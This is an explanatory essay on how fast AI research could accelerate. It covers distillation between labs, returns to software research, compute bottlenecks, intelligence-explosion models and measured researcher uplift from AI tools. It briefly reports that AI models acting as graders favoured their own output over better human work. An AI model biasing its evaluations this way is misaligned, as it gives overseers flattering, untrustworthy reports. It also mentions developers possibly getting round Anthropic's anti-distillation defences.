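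AI research leaks when researchers gossip, publish papers or change employers. Just knowing that something works can be enough to make others put serious effort into it. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information. Several companies built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1, sometimes with several times less training compute.

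Epoch AI points out that even a rival who understood a new method on the day of its release might need about three months to train a model with it. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model that was two months old, so Moonshot probably didn't wait for that model and then copy its methods from scratch. The two companies were probably making much of the same progress at the same time. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which would be odd if they could get all the results they needed from others.

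Knowledge also leaks in both directions. Large AI companies read academic papers and can take anything they like from open models, and researchers move from small organisations to rich ones as well as from rich ones to small ones. A leak to a rival shortens the rival's lag, but it need not change who is ahead if the leader learns just as much in return.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, more clearly helps the follower. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. A developer can distil DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model with about four billion tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation could let a developer nearly match a leading model's abilities with several times less computing power, though probably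 not ten times less.

A small model can learn only so much from a larger one's answers. R1 scored 79.8% on competition mathematics problems. A version with 32 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers a model uses for each token) scored 72.6% after training on R1's answers, while one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their developers had in mind and worse elsewhere. Epoch AI thinks followers still need to run large-scale training by trial and error, which requires computing power and practice environments.

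American companies have tried to block distillation. 佘 (2026) argues in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on the Chinese market, that the improvement in Moonshot's K3.1 Pro after Anthropic strengthened its defences disproves the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on copying. The improvement does count against the strongest version of that claim, but it doesn't settle how much distillation contributes, because Moonshot could have used answers it collected from Anthropic's models earlier or got round the defences. The most reliable defence is to withhold a model altogether, because nobody can collect answers from a model they can't use, but the developer would then lose the sales.

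Chips are another obstacle for followers because, unlike software, they cannot be downloaded. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That imbalance could grow if American export controls keep tightening and new American data centres open on schedule. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run, when China may make more of its own chips.

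A lead in customers could lengthen the lag as well. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could train models directly on feedback from their users. The developer of an open model often doesn't see how people use it, because they run it on their own computers. A company with more users would then get a better model, which would attract more users. Rivals could not get the same data by reading its papers or hiring its staff.

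The leading companies can also run more copies of the best models on their own research. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that this advantage was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. It expected the advantage to become decisive within a few years, and thought the leaders could then extend their lead even if everyone's share of the world's chips stayed the same.

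## Whether software research returns enough to feed itself

Running more copies of a model on AI research keeps speeding up progress only if the copies multiply faster than new ideas become harder to find. Economists describe this race with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain technological progress in general. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

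$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency $A$. On the right, $L$ is research input and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress, and less than 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ is above zero if each improvement makes the next one harder to find, as Bloom and his co-authors found for chips and crops. The returns to software research are $r = \lambda/\beta$. If research input keeps doubling, efficiency eventually doubles $r$ times for each doubling of input.

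While people do the research, $L$ grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI systems do all of it, $L$ depends on how many copies a company's chips can run. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many copies on the same chips, so $L$ rises in proportion to $A$ and the equation becomes

$$\text{growth rate} \propto A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

Progress speeds up if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, which is the same as $r > 1$.

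Suppose $\beta$ is 1. If $r$ is 0.83, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 11%, so the next doubling takes 12% longer. After ten doublings, the next one takes more than three times as long as the first. If $r$ is 1.25, each doubling takes 16% less time than the last, and after ten doublings the next takes less than a fifth as long as the first. Under the equation, infinitely many doublings would then fit into 6.3 times the length of the first one. Chan and colleagues put the first at about 4.5 months, so efficiency would become infinite in a little over two years. Nobody expects infinite efficiency, since chips and algorithms have physical limits, but the equation could still describe much of the growth before those limits.

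The value of $r$ determines whether progress speeds up, and the difference between $\lambda$ and $\beta$ determines how sharply. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, also uses an $r$ of 1.25, but with a $\lambda$ of 0.4 and a $\beta$ of 0.32. Each doubling then takes only about 5% less time than the one before.

### Estimates of r

The quickest way to estimate $r$ is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Erdil and colleagues tried this on Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. The number of tests per day grew by 23% a year and the program's efficiency by 55%, which gives an $r$ of 2.4. But this method works only if both grow at steady rates, and Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network. A statistical model fitted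 to both series over time, which allows for jumps, gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is only a little more than one standard error below the threshold of 1, so the chess data suggest a feedback loop that dies out but do not rule out one that accelerates.

Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of improvement for each of four other fields, over periods of four to 21 years. They measured research input by counting the people who had published papers on the subject. Even the rate of improvement was sometimes a rough guess. For SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a long logical formula true, earlier researchers had concluded that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues therefore assumed that the algorithms improved at the rate of Moore's law, doubling every two years. *GATE* takes its 1.25 from this set of estimates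 and allows for about tenfold uncertainty in $\beta$.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applied the same method to language models and got a higher central estimate than for computer vision or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Ho and Whitfill also tried to measure research input directly, using OpenAI's staff and computing power after the release of ChatGPT. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold and computing power 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of language models tripled. With two thirds of the weight on computing power, these figures give an $r$ of about 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues made a rougher calculation, mostly from data up to 2025. In it, research input and efficiency both triple each year, which gives an $r$ of 1. They think research input is growing much faster now that AI does more of the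 coding, but they lack the spending figures to include this.

| What the estimate covers | Estimate by | Central value of $r$ | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming (planning under constraints) | Erdil and colleagues | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
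| SAT solvers | Erdil and colleagues | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Language models, from papers | Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Language models, from OpenAI's inputs | Ho and Whitfill | 0.96 | None given |
| Leading developers | Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | None given |

According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), this kind of evidence suggests that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. But Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives only about a 50% chance that software feedback alone would sustain an acceleration. It gives 65% for feedback through better chip technology and 80% for feedback through producing more chips, although those loops are slower.

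### Why the estimates are weak

Counting papers in one field leaves out relevant research from other fields. Language models, for example, use residual connections, which pass information past some of a network's layers and which computer vision researchers had worked on first. Counting only OpenAI's staff and chips leaves out the academic work that OpenAI builds on. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI has. If so, including it would lower the growth rate of research input and raise the estimate of $r$.

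Growth in hardware probably makes the estimates too high instead. AI companies acquired vastly more chips over the same years, and some software advances only pay off on large machines. The transformer, for example, greatly improves models trained with a lot of computing power but helps small ones relatively little. Crediting all of that gain to researchers overestimates what they could do with a fixed stock of chips, which is how a software explosion would begin. However, Chan and colleagues point out that most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and counting those would raise $r$.

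Steady growth causes a different problem. If research input and efficiency both rise smoothly, the data are enough to estimate the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$ but not each number separately. When Erdil and colleagues reanalysed Bloom's figures for the whole American economy, the two series moved together so closely that 67 years of data were about as useful as three for separating $\lambda$ from $\beta$. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that research input had no effect.

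This makes forecasts of how quickly progress would accelerate much less reliable than forecasts of whether it would. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to get a $\lambda$ of 1.40 and a $\beta$ of 1.01. They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if there were no other bottleneck. But a $\lambda$ above 1 means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace, which Ho and Whitfill themselves call unrealistic. Halving both exponents leaves their ratio, $r$, unchanged but lengthens the year and a half to about two years and eight months.

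It is also unclear whether $A$ measures the right thing. Nearly all the AI estimates use the computing power needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can employ depends on the computing power needed to run one. Adding researchers also differs from making them smarter. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinite copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. If one brilliant researcher can do what any number of mediocre ones can't, gains in ability could matter much more than these estimates suggest.

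### Before full automation

While people still do part of the research, better software raises research input less than proportionally, so an $r$ above 1 is not enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. With an $r$ of 1, they find that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since early 2025 has been 9% a point, but this relies on Anthropic engineers' reports of a fourfold speed-up, which the researchers consider very likely an overestimate.

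The gap between 9% and 15% offers limited reassurance because the threshold depends on $r$. If $r$ were 1.9, the central estimate for language models, the threshold would be about 8%, and a 9% gain would exceed it. In a note published by METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calculation very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

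### Whether computing power holds research back

The analysis so far assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles research input. But researchers also need chips to run experiments, and a million AI systems waiting for the same machines might achieve little more than a thousand. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute. If it is high, a company can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run, but if it is low, extra thinking soon adds almost nothing.

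In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out the conditions under which fully automated research would lead to an intelligence explosion if a company's stock of chips stayed fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | $r > 1$ |
| Exactly 1 | Labour's weight in research × $r > 1$ |
| Below 1 | $\beta < 0$, so ideas get easier to find |

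In the bottom row, adding AI workers cannot increase the amount of useful research beyond a certain limit. An explosion could then happen only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, and in that case human researchers could have set one off on their own. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

With an elasticity of exactly 1, the answer depends on labour's weight. Ho and Whitfill estimate this weight at about a third, based on how OpenAI divided its spending. At that weight, $r$ would have to exceed 3, and none of their estimates of $r$ is that high. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55, $r$ would have to exceed only 1.8, and the language-model estimate of 1.9 would be just high enough.

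To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As chips became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more computing power per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, well within the range where $r > 1$ would be enough for an intelligence explosion.

They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers learn little from small experiments and need ones close to the size of the largest models. Those models have grown so quickly that each experiment has become more expensive, even relative to wages, despite cheaper chips. The companies kept paying for these experiments, as one would expect if people and large experiments can't replace each other. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in the economic model but statistically indistinguishable from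 zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would contribute nothing.

It isn't possible to tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant throughout the data, and they acknowledge that it could make the −0.10 estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The 2.58 estimate is also fragile, since it fell to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu priced computing power differently.

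More efficient software might also ease the bottleneck by letting a company run more experiments on the same chips. If an efficiency gain doubles both the workforce and the number of useful experiments, the condition goes back to $r > 1$ whatever the elasticity. This works if experiments can stay the same size. If the company uses the gain to train a more ambitious model, and experiments have to grow too, the number it can run doesn't change. The benefit therefore depends largely on how well small experiments predict what will work at full scale. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but nobody knows how far such extrapolation will go.

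A ceiling on research might also be too high to matter much. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers an elasticity of about five sixths, just inside the bottom row of the table. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That would fit ten years of progress into four months, though the speed-up would fade as ideas became harder to find. If labour and compute have equal weight, the ceiling drops from 32-fold at an elasticity of five sixths to twofold at a half.

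Computing power limits how many researchers can be useful at once, but so do the time experiments take and the need to make some discoveries in sequence. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises the standard equation for assuming that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. The article says automated research will probably still produce a technological explosion, but it describes the usual extrapolation as implausible.

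### How long each round takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, as though each gain took effect at once. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) adds the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, called the generation time. When a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the feedback grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap, whereas an AI developer's steps could take months.

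Ord proves that, however large the gains in each generation, efficiency can't become infinite by any fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. In a toy model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then work twice as fast and double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite. If the generations instead took one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total would grow without limit, so speed would never become infinite.

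This rules out the mathematical infinity but still allows an explosion. Suppose a new model takes three months and each one squares the efficiency of the last, going from 2 to 4, 16 and 256. Efficiency then grows much faster than exponentially, even though the developer completes at most four rounds a year. A rival one round behind would start with half the leader's efficiency and have a sixteenth of it six months later. For the same reason, Ord expects this kind of feedback to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

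### From r to one developer's lead

Hanson's condition compares one developer with everyone else. Suppose two developers have fully automated their research, own equal numbers of chips and share nothing. Each developer's growth rate is proportional to its $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. If $r$ is above 1, the developer with the better software grows faster and its lead widens. If $r$ is below 1, the leading developer grows more slowly, because it has used up more of the easy ideas, and its lead narrows.

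The table shows the leader's efficiency divided by the follower's when the follower stays three months behind on the same path. It assumes that $\beta$ is 1, the leader's next doubling takes 4.5 months, and the generation time is too short to matter.

| $r$ | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 1.7 times | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.25 | 1.5 times | 2.0 times | 8.4 times |

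The lag stays at three months in both rows, so even the widening lead comes entirely from faster progress.

Having more chips can easily outweigh having better software. At an $r$ of 1.25, a leader with software twice as efficient as its rival's grows about 19% faster, but the rival can match that growth rate with only 15% more chips. Even if $r$ were 0.83, so that progress at both companies was slowing down, the software of a developer with twice as many chips would eventually approach 30 times the efficiency of its rival's.

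A widening lead can also fall far short of Hanson's condition. Suppose a leader faces nine equal rivals, again with $r$ at 1.25, $\beta$ at 1 and the same number of chips each. The leader would need software about 6,600 times as efficient as theirs to achieve more doublings a year than all nine combined. But if the rivals all make the same discoveries and each discovery counts only once, the leader has to outpace only one of them, and any lead is enough. So with the same $r$ and the same companies, the leader could meet the condition almost at once or only near the end of an explosion, depending on how much the rivals' work overlaps.

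If developers share their results, they all work with the same $A$, so an $r$ above 1 speeds them all up without changing their shares of innovation. The feedback could also extend beyond software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research in several sectors whose discoveries help one another, in an economy that spends its extra output on more research. In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years, without any single company leading.

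The published estimates of $r$ describe something closer to a field where developers share their discoveries. Papers come from the whole field, and even the estimate based on OpenAI's staff and chips counts efficiency gains from across the industry as their output. A secretive developer could still read what others publish, but its growing workforce would speed up only its own discoveries, so its private feedback loop might be much weaker than the field's. None of these estimates isolates the returns that one developer gets from its own discoveries.

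Even if researchers knew $r$ precisely for one developer, they could not tell whether any project meets Hanson's condition without separate evidence on each developer's chips, its pace of progress and how much its rivals learn from it.

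## How much AI adds to the work of building AI

Until AI systems can do research by themselves, they speed it up mainly by helping people. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies a human researcher's effective output. At an uplift of 2, a researcher with AI gets as much done as they would working twice as fast without it. Staff at AI companies often estimate their own uplift at above 2, but in one careful experiment, AI slowed programmers down without their noticing.

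### Experiments with programmers

METR ran the experiment from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they already worked on, and METR decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. If the developers had chosen the tasks, they might have saved AI for the easy ones, which would have made it look more useful than it was. METR (2026) now reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

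The trial was small, and its participants knew their projects so well that AI was probably less useful to them than it would be to a newcomer. A reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, assumes that AI's effect varies between settings as much as the effects of medical and economic treatments do. On that assumption, a repeat of the trial with the same AI tools could find that tasks take anywhere from 55% less time to almost three times as long. The reanalysis puts the probability of a slowdown at 66% to 79%.

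The developers' mistake about their own speed matters more today than the slowdown. AI has improved a great deal since the slowdown was measured, but much of the evidence from inside AI companies is still people's estimates of their own productivity.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% increase in time, so neither result ruled out a slowdown.

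METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

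When developers leave a few tasks out of a trial, the results can hide a large gain from AI. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. All ten take 20 hours with AI and 38 without, so AI makes the developer 1.9 times as fast. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, the trial shows no effect.

Some participants also failed to finish tasks once they learned that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while their AI agents ran and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up.

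Trials could instead overstate the speed-up. *cyborg evals* argues that engineers now depend on AI so heavily that they have become slower without it, and imagines a task that took eight hours in 2024 and now takes 20 by hand. If the same engineer can do it in four hours with AI, a trial today would find a fivefold speed-up. But the engineer is only twice as fast as in 2024, and this smaller figure is the relevant one for whether AI research has sped up.

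METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the refusals by letting everyone use AI. METR asked all participants to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further.) It randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and allowed eight hours of active human work. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

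The pilot had only one task, which suits AI unusually well because a program can check after every change whether the script has become faster. The 1.8 figure also covers only human time, so it wouldn't reflect Fable 5 working longer between instructions or using more computing power. Because nobody worked without AI, the pilot can't measure the total uplift from either model.

For Hanson's condition, though, comparing two models may be more useful than comparing one model with no AI. All the leading developers use AI, so each one's advantage depends on how much better its private model is than the models its rivals have. In Greenblatt's formula, making labour 1.8 times as productive with the same chips raises research output by a factor of about 1.4. If one developer's staff had Fable 5 while everyone else had only Opus 4.6, and the gain on this task held for all their work, the developer's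 $p$ would also rise by a factor of about 1.4. At the end of 2025, OpenAI needed a factor of 2.5 to match the other four leading developers combined.

### What the code counts measure

AI companies can observe far more work than any trial covers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer. By May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of merged code, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

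The share of merged code that Claude writes, 80%, is a poor guide to uplift. If engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times everything they merged in 2024. People are unlikely to write more code by hand now than before they had Claude. Anthropic explains that the remainder includes code that other programs generate automatically and some of Claude's code that Anthropic's records fail to attribute to it.

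Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Quality seems to have improved, though. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026. The company also found that people couldn't review code as fast as Claude produced it, so review became a bottleneck. When one part of a job gets faster, the other parts limit the total gain. If coding takes half of an engineer's time and becomes instantaneous, but the other work takes as long as before, the engineer is only twice as fast.

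In March 2026 Anthropic also asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate their gains.

METR's first trial allows a crude correction for that. Developers in the trial took 19% longer but thought they had saved about 20% of their time, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were equally mistaken, their real gain would be about 2.7 times. But there is no strong reason to expect the same error from people who use much better tools all day.

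The survey question also leaves room for different readings. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt separates several things that a fourfold gain could mean:

- The company would do equally well if its staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.
- The company would do equally well if it had no AI but four times as many similar staff. This is a much smaller gain, because extra people get in one another's way and can't shorten a chain of steps that have to happen in order.
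- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This could be true even if much of that work was worth doing only because AI made it so cheap.

Greenblatt thought the first meaning was very unlikely to be true of Anthropic. He guessed, with low confidence, that AI sped up the company's staff by a factor of about 1.55, and research engineering alone by 1.75. He said that if he came to believe the fourfold speed-up was real, his median forecast for when coding would be automated would move from about four years away to 1.3 years.

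One of Anthropic's examples shows how much the readings can differ. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Measured by time saved, the gain was very large. But Anthropic had long put the work off and presumably wouldn't have paid anyone to spend four years on it, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's usual work.

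METR makes the same distinction between AI's effects on the tasks people used to do, the tasks they do now, and the value of their work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about speed and value separately, defining value as what the respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable. The median worker reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR has doubts about the size of even this gain because it is self-reported.

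### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tries to work out the uplift from the code itself. (Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.) He treats research as a combination of coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and running experiments. In the simplest version, a researcher's output is

$$Y = q_c^{\,\beta} \, q_o^{\,1-\beta}$$

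where $q_c$ is the amount of code, $q_o$ is the amount of other work, and $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If AI multiplies the amount of code by $M$ and leaves other work unchanged, the uplift is

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

Kwa sets $\beta$ to one half, roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable. With $M = 8$, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

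This version fixes the elasticity of substitution between code and other work at 1. The true elasticity, $\sigma$, could be lower if extra code is nearly useless without extra thinking, or higher if researchers can write code in place of other work. The choice would normally matter a lot, but it matters very little here because Kwa infers how much AI sped up each hour of coding from how much code people actually produced.

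| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If $\sigma$ is 0.5, researchers who can code faster soon have too little other work to go with the code, so they spend less of their time coding. They produce eight times as much code only if AI makes each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. At that point they spend 83% of their time on other work, up from 50%, so they get more of that done too. If $\sigma$ is 2, researchers spend more of their time coding instead. They produce eight times as much code with a speed-up of less than five, but their other work shrinks to a third of what it was. The speed-up is much larger in the first case, but the extra code is much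 more valuable in the second, so AI adds about the same amount to research overall in both.

They cancel so well only because output happened to rise about eightfold. Kwa shows that the effect of small changes in $\sigma$ vanishes when $M$ is $e^2$, or about 7.4. If code output had risen 30-fold, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.5 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 8.5 at an elasticity of 2. So this method's estimate will become less certain as Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

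Very low elasticities don't fit the data. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, researchers would have no reason to more than double their code output, however fast AI made coding. At an elasticity of 0.3, Anthropic's researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time coding, which Kwa finds implausible.

The result depends much more on $\beta$. The uplift is 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, exactly 2 if they spent one third, and 4.3 if they spent 70%. Anthropic's count covers everyone who contributes code, many of whom are engineers, so a typical researcher may have spent less time coding than a typical contributor. Kwa acknowledges that a more thorough analysis should vary $\beta$.

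AI probably also helps more with routine, low-stakes code than with high-stakes code, where a mistake would do more harm. Kwa models this by setting the speed-up on high-stakes code to the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. If researchers used to split their coding time evenly between the two, AI must now make low-stakes code about 23 times as fast to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. The uplift is then 2.5, and it ranges from 2.3 to 2.7 across the splits he finds plausible.

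### How the uplift could be below 2

Claude may use more lines than a person would to do the same thing. Kwa estimates that in METR's first trial, the ten developers for whom he could make the comparison wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. Adjusting for the central estimate reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and the uplift in the version with two kinds of code to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that, because code per person was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI was writing most of it, and later models don't seem much wordier. But he concedes that people who no longer have time to read their code might let it bloat.

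Another possibility is that much of the extra code does something new but not very useful. Kwa says his colleagues at METR now generate things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another. Suppose five of every eight lines Anthropic merges today are of this kind and are worth a tenth as much as ordinary code. The eight lines are then worth only 3.5 ordinary ones, and the uplift is about 1.9. Kwa's equations already allow for some loss of value as people write more code, so this correction would partly count that loss twice.

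Researchers may also divide their time badly. Kwa assumes that they allocate their hours to get the most research done, but writing code with AI can be more fun than other work, and a company may push its staff to do it. Suppose AI makes coding five times as fast, and researchers raise their coding time from 50% to 80% in response. They produce eight times as much code, the same increase Anthropic reports, but only 40% as much of everything else. With an elasticity of 1, their uplift is 1.8, but it would have been 2.2 if they had kept coding for half their time.

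These effects could combine, and a count of merged lines would show none of them. On the other hand, Kwa's figure leaves out any help with work other than coding. If AI also made that work 1.3 times as fast, his simplest estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. He settles on an uplift of about 2.5 and thinks a figure below 2 is unlikely. Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 was for an earlier month and a broader range of activities, but they probably still disagree. Anthropic could narrow the gap between them by checking how its staff divide their time and how many lines Claude needs for a given function.

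An uplift of 2.5 would make research only about 1.7 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, because experiments still need chips. Kwa uses a slightly higher uplift of 2.83 and gets almost 1.8. METR has since estimated a slightly larger gain, with the pace of Anthropic's progress roughly doubling, as reported by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Even the full gain would leave Anthropic far from Hanson's condition. At the end of 2025, Anthropic needed a $p$ of 4.2 to match the other four leading developers, so a factor of 1.7 wouldn't be enough even if none of them used AI. But all four do, and if Anthropic's staff had an uplift of 2.5 and everyone else's had 2, Anthropic's advantage would raise its $p$ by only 13%.

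### How much AI does alone

Uplift is a poor measure of how close a developer is to the crossover, where a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. If research goes twice as fast with AI as without it, removing AI would halve the progress, which suggests that AI is responsible for half. But removing the people would eliminate nearly all of it. Because each depends on the other, their contributions add up to more than 100%, and uplift can't be used to split the credit between them. A more informative question is which parts of the work AI can do without people.

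In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much AI contributes to building AI, based on a scale from Epoch AI that resembles the levels used for self-driving cars. At the top level, AI does the work with no human involvement. One level down, it does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

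Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned each a level of automation. If the 26% of work that Claude leads is mostly routine, its share of the progress could be much smaller.

Letting Claude grade Claude is also risky. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better human work. A grader with that bias might overstate how much Claude contributes, although the rise from under 1% to 26% is too large for a constant bias to explain.

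AI works best on its own when someone else has set the goal and a program can measure progress towards it. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it make the training code for a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold speed-up as a speed-up in real training, because it depends on how inefficient the original code was.

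Anthropic's most impressive example is a complete research project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor did on its own and how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. Over about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of that gap. A group of Claude agents closed 97%. The agents came up with hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

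The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power. If the two people worked normal weeks, they put in about 80 hours between them, a tenth of the agents' time. The agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, which can be a large part of a research project. Even so, $18,000 is less than many researchers cost for a month, and a company could start a hundred such projects at once if it had enough good questions.

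### Tests of independent research

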